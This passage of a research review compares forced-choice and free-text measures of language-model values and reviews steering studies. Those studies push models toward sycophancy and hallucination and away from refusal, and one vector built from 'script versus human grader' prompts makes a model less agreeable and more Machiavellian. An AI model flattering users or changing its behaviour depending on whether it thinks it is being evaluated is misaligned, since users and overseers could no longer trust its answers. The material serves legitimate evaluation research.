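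Researchers can check item by item whether a preference is real. If a margin of 0.2 nats keeps its sign in both option orders, with new labels and in several paraphrases, the model has a weak but repeatable preference. If the sign changes with the wording, the format probably produced the answer. Even a repeatable preference may have little effect on users. In the task-choice experiment, all 20 models tended to avoid questions that called for ethical judgments, so a forced choice may measure an opinion that a model would rarely express unprompted.

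### Weaknesses of free-text measures

Free text avoids the problem of forced answers, but someone has to score it. Two people scored 100 of the written answers about human rights on the five-point scale. They gave the same score to only 56 percent of the answers, but were within one point on 95 percent. An automatic judge can't be shown to be more accurate than the human ratings used to check it. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but it refused more than half the time. Agreement can be better, as in the study of value conflicts, where Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

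A judge's accuracy also depends on whose ratings serve as the standard. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the difference. Experts and the public might differ in the same way over what counts as a loyal answer.

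Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other. It also notes that raw agreement is misleading when one label dominates. Two judges who each label a random 95 percent of answers "safe" will agree 90.5 percent of the time on average.

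The scoring method can create or remove a gap between stated and revealed preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from chatbots with how they rated the replies. The match was near zero when the researchers measured a reply's qualities with text statistics, and positive when they used other participants' impressions. A weak correlation between margins and written answers could likewise come from a poor method of scoring the writing.

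Topic selection is another problem, because a conversation about money may contain no evidence about loyalty, even if the speaker cares about it greatly. *AI and My Values* (2026) had a language model infer people's values from their chats. The model's rankings correlated at about 0.58 with a standard questionnaire, and it did worse on values that had never come up. When researchers test a model, they choose the topics themselves, so prompts about friendship and prompts about public policy could give the same model different value profiles.

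Models also hedge in written answers. Didenko and colleagues describe a spot check in which five of six written answers from GPT-4 took neither side. If a researcher drops such answers, only the unusual ones that take a side remain, and if the researcher gives them a middle score, a model with a firm policy of neutrality looks the same as an undecided one.

A small sample of answers can miss minority views completely. Shen and colleagues calculate that, at a temperature of 0.7, an option with a probability of 10 percent has an 81 percent chance of never appearing in five samples. This temperature makes unlikely answers rarer. With two options, it reduces the 10 percent to about 4 percent, so the chance that all five samples miss the option is $0.96^5$, or roughly 0.81. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends dozens of samples per question.

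### Choosing and writing as different measurements

These weaknesses raise the possibility that both formats measure the same values and that noise hides the agreement. Song and colleagues' results allow a rough check. If only random error separated the questionnaires from the replies, their correlation would equal the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Taking 0.74 as the reliability of the questionnaires, the reliability of the reply scores would have to be

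$$\frac{0.31^2}{0.74}\approx0.13$$

The replies linked to the same value were so inconsistent that such a low figure is possible. But a measure that noisy would provide little information about a model's values in any format.

Random error also doesn't explain why tradition rose in all ten models when they wrote about conflicts, or why models moved from harmlessness towards autonomy in conversation. These shared shifts could come from a bias in the judge or in the choice of scenarios, or from a real difference between the two tasks. A forced choice has the model compare considerations that the researcher picked out, while a written answer also depends on which considerations the model mentions, how much it qualifies them and whether it recommends anything. A model could favour the loyal option whenever one is offered and still rarely bring up loyalty in its advice.

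It is therefore safer to treat a loyalty margin and a free-text loyalty score as measures of different things. The margin describes how a model chooses between a loyal option and its alternative, while the score describes how much loyalty the model expresses in writing, so an average of the two would have no clear meaning.

A researcher could use this position to excuse any measure that fails to agree with another, so each measure should have to predict something within its own format. A loyalty margin should predict choices on new topics where a model has to pick from a list, for example when it works as an agent and selects one of several permitted actions. A free-text score should predict the advice the model gives in conversations the researcher did not write.

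## Whether a shift in choices carries over to written answers

Forced choices and written answers, like two question formats, can give a model different scores but show the same shift after an intervention, or give similar scores but show different shifts. The table shows both possibilities for an intervention that raises a model's loyalty score in forced choices. The forced-choice scores are in nats and sum to zero, and the text scores are a judge's ratings from 0 to 10.

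| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, before | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Forced choice, after | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Text in case 1, before | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Text in case 1, after | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Text in case 2, before | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Text in case 2, after | 8 | 5 | 4 |

In case 1, the text scores initially rank the values in the opposite order to the forced-choice scores. But loyalty gains on the other two values in both formats, and the two sets of changes correlate at 1. This could happen if the writing prompts were mostly about friendship, which would raise the loyalty score by the same amount before and after the intervention. In case 2, care scores highest in both formats before and after the intervention, but the text scores show a gain for care instead of loyalty, and the changes correlate at −0.5.

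A model's questionnaire scores and written replies could therefore agree only weakly and still change in the same way. Most researchers who have measured both before and after the same intervention steered behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so their results apply to moral values only by analogy.

### Sycophancy, refusal and hallucination

Raj (2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*) steered four Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours. Raj computed each steering vector from activations at the answer position, using questions with two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Raj chose the layer where steering shifted the answers most, then the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated accuracy loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit. These settings stayed fixed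 in all later tests.

On new two-option questions, the vectors raised the intended answer's share of the probability by an average of 0.124 across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength. Random vectors of the same length raised it by about 0.001.

Raj then tested three of the behaviours in written answers, allowing accuracy to fall by at most 3 percentage points. Each model answered 24 open questions per behaviour when steered away from the behaviour, when unsteered, and when steered towards it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4 and was not told which model had written them or how Raj had steered it.

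| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering shifted sycophancy in both directions. Refusal fell when Raj steered away from it but did not rise when Raj steered towards it. Hallucination, which here means inventing facts or accepting false premises, rose slightly with steering in either direction. A vector that made the models less accurate in general could have this effect whichever way it pointed. The same settings lowered accuracy on a set of school maths problems by about 10 percentage points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

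The hallucination vectors did transfer to new questions that still had two options. On 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. Their failure on written answers is therefore more likely due to the change of format than to the change of questions. But vectors normally lose some of their effect on new questions, even when the format stays the same. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, or the reverse, the median vector kept only 46.5 percent of its effect.

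When an answer reached 2,056 tokens, Raj reran it with a limit of 4,096, but 12 steered answers still did not finish. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven when steered away from refusal and five when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these answers along with the other two answers to the same prompt, which kept the comparison paired but left out the prompts where steering did the most damage, including 29 percent of the refusal prompts for Llama 3.1. A two-option test can't detect this kind of failure because it measures only one token.

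Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings. Gao and colleagues did so in a similar test on older models. They applied published vectors for the same three behaviours to two Llama 2 chat models from 2023. Three judges scored 918 written answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median. On a sample of 180 answers, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.927 with the human scores, about the same as the correlation between two human raters (0.930).

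| | A/B margin shift, 7B model (nats) | A/B margin shift, 13B model (nats) | Change in text score, 7B model | Change in text score, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 2.82 | 3.81 | 0.29 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | 2.80 | 3.76 | −0.36 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | −0.29 | −0.66 | 1.74 | 0.49 |

On average across the two models, steering towards refusal raised the margin by 3.3 nats but lowered the text score by 0.13 points. Steering towards sycophancy lowered the margin by 0.48 nats but raised the text score by 1.11 points. Steering towards hallucination raised both measures.

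Neither model on its own shows a clear reversal for sycophancy. The smaller model became more sycophantic in writing and the larger model's A/B margin clearly fell, but the smaller model's fall on the A/B items and the larger model's rise in writing could both be due to chance. Hallucination in writing clearly rose only in the larger model. Gao and colleagues steered twice as strongly for the written answers as for the A/B items, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable.

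The refusal result is the most informative because a push towards a particular answer letter can't explain it. When the researchers swapped the answer letters, the margin shifts for refusal and hallucination stayed between 0.94 and 1.10 times their original size. The refusal vector passed this relabelling test, so it was following the meaning of the answers, but it had no clear effect on what the model wrote.

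However, the text scores may not have had room to change. For GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, the average change in refusal was exactly zero, with a confidence interval of zero width. This would happen if the models already refused, or already complied, on nearly every prompt. In Raj's test the average score without steering was 2.62 out of 4, which leaves more room, although scores on individual prompts could still have been at either end of the scale.

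### Personality

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* reports a similar gap for extraversion. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters and used regression to find the directions in its activations that predicted the characters' scores. They then asked the model to pick the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. Steering moved the picks from introverted to extraverted.

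The text hardly seemed to change on open prompts, such as one about a difficult decision and one about an unhappy customer. But the researchers read the outputs without scoring them, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Some of the prompts, such as "What are the primary colors?", also leave little room for personality.

The 2026 paper *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts, which told Qwen3.6 27B either that a script would check its answer or that a person would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model's written answers less agreeable, less open and more Machiavellian, as rated from 0 to 100 by another model. Its choices on TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test, shifted in the same direction, but the effects were weaker.

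A reader who repeated the written test reported in a comment that agreeableness fell from 77 to 62 and openness from 84 to 68, while Machiavellianism stayed at 34. A random vector changed agreeableness by 1 point and openness by 3.

The two formats in this experiment were more alike than a probability margin and an essay are. In both, the model reasoned before answering, and the researchers took its multiple-choice answers from its text instead of from token probabilities. The experiment shows that choices and written answers can shift together, but a margin measured without letting the model reason first might not have shifted.

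### Training and prompting

The closest evidence on moral values comes from Song and colleagues, who compared the base and post-trained versions of four Qwen and Gemma models on their questionnaires and on the likelihood of realistic replies. Base models can't reliably write a rating, so the researchers read the probabilities of the numbered options for both versions and averaged them over both option orders.

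Benevolence and universalism are two of Schwartz's values that overlap with care and fairness, and agreeableness is a personality trait. Post-training raised the questionnaire scores for these three in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.88 points on scales of five or six points. The likelihood of the matching replies rose in seven cases and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

The replies changed in similar ways across models, so random error doesn't explain the mismatch well. Song and colleagues compared the changes across all ten of Schwartz's values using cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and −1 for opposite ones. The changes in reply likelihood had an average cosine of 0.78 between models. Within each model, however, they did not match the changes in the questionnaire, with an average cosine of −0.10.

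The shared change in the replies may have little to do with values, because post-training also changes the length and style of reply a model tends to give, and the reply scores depend on both.

This mismatch does not show up in a comparison of levels. The average rank correlation between questionnaire values and reply values was nearly the same in the base models (0.32) and the post-trained ones (0.34).

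Post-training may also have made the models better at answering according to the value they detect in a question. On the original values questionnaire, the intended value explained 42 percent of the variation between items before post-training and 61 percent after. On Song and colleagues' version, rewritten to be less obvious, the share stayed at about 45 percent. This difference appeared in all four model pairs, but four is too few for a firm conclusion.

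Prompting produced a similar gap. The researchers told seven models to answer as members of eight groups, such as women or people aged 80 or over, and compared the resulting changes with how these groups differ from the average in a European survey of 37,398 people. The changes resembled the real differences on the long questionnaire, where the average cosine was 0.60, but not in the replies, where it was −0.03.

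The male and female persona prompts both moved the model's replies towards the women's pattern in the survey, which suggests that the prompts changed the replies in a way unrelated to the persona. The change in replies had a cosine of −0.59 with men's difference from the overall survey average under the male prompt, and 0.62 with women's difference under the female prompt. Men and women have to differ from that average in opposite directions, so the negative cosine also indicates a shift towards the women's pattern.

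### Why the formats respond differently

A margin depends on the probabilities at one position, while a written answer depends on hundreds of positions in succession. Take two replies of $T$ tokens each, and let $\delta_t$ be the change that steering makes to the log-probability of token $t$ in the first reply minus the change for the matching token in the second. The log-odds between the replies change by

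$$\Delta M=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

If steering favours each token of a flattering reply over its counterpart in a critical reply by 0.02 nats, the difference adds up to 3 nats over 150 tokens. This multiplies the odds of the flattering reply over the critical one by about 20, even though the margin at any single position barely changes. Sycophancy could have risen this way in the Llama 2 models' text without rising on the A/B items. A vector can also add 3 nats to the margin at the position of an answer letter but have very little effect on a reply that has no such position.

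The start of a reply can also be a poor predictor of the rest. In an example that Raj picked for its strong contrast, a user asks how to avoid paying taxes. Llama 3.1, steered away from refusal, first writes that it can't provide information on that, then lists several ways to reduce a tax bill. A score based on the first few tokens would count this reply as a refusal.

A large margin can also shift without changing the choice. If the margin for refusal rises by 3.3 nats, from −6 to −2.7, the model will still comply about 94 percent of the time.

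The source of the vector also matters. In their written tests, Raj and Gao and colleagues used vectors taken from the position of an answer to a two-option question. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built theirs from complete replies in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They instructed three models to show a behaviour or its opposite, then took the difference of means over the resulting text with the instruction removed.

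In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with such a vector raised the written hallucination score from 0.26 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vector taken only from the last token of each reply raised it from 0.25 to at most 0.39. A suitable vector can therefore easily steer hallucination in this model's writing. The comparison with Raj's weaker result isn't exact, because Hundia and colleagues chose the layer and steering strength based on written answers and limited only the loss of fluency, not the loss of general accuracy.

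Hundia and colleagues also tested whether they could tell from a model's activations if steering had worked on a particular question. For three of five behaviours, the position of a multiple-choice answer's activations along the steering direction almost perfectly indicated whether the answer showed the behaviour. In written replies, this relationship varied widely between models and behaviours. They suggest that multiple-choice tests are simpler because they have few possible answers, a single token to read and no text over which the model can drift. A check on activations that works for forced choices therefore needs to be validated separately on written answers.

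Context in the prompt can override a vector completely. In the extraversion experiment, the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, and the model then picked the statements that fitted the description at every steering strength, even when the vector pushed towards introversion. Open questions often contain similar cues. A reply to a customer complaint should be polite whatever the model's personality, and a user who says that the victim of the beating is her brother gives the model a strong reason to recommend going to the police, even if a loyalty vector pushes the other way.

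### How far the analogies extend to moral values

None of these experiments changed the weight a model gives to care or loyalty and then measured both its choices and its written answers. Song and colleagues measured values, but post-training changes a model in so many ways that their result can't show what changing only one value would do. The other experiments concern behaviours and personality traits.

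Sycophancy is closer to a moral value than refusal or hallucination is, because it involves weighing the user's approval against other considerations such as accuracy, and because a reply can be more or less sycophantic. Models learn when to refuse through safety training, and hallucination depends partly on what a model knows, so a loyalty vector may not behave like a vector for either. Sycophancy vectors changed written answers in the intended direction in both steering studies, which suggests that vectors for moral values could do so too. But in the Llama 2 models the A/B margin did not show this change, so a researcher who measured only the margin would have concluded that the vector did not work.

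A direct test would pose the same moral dilemmas with and without listed options, before and after steering. The open versions should include dilemmas where the unsteered model recommends the loyal act only some of the time, so that steering could make that recommendation more or less frequent. The judge should score the recommendation separately from how often the reply mentions loyalty, because a vector could make a model talk about loyalty more while still recommending telling the police.
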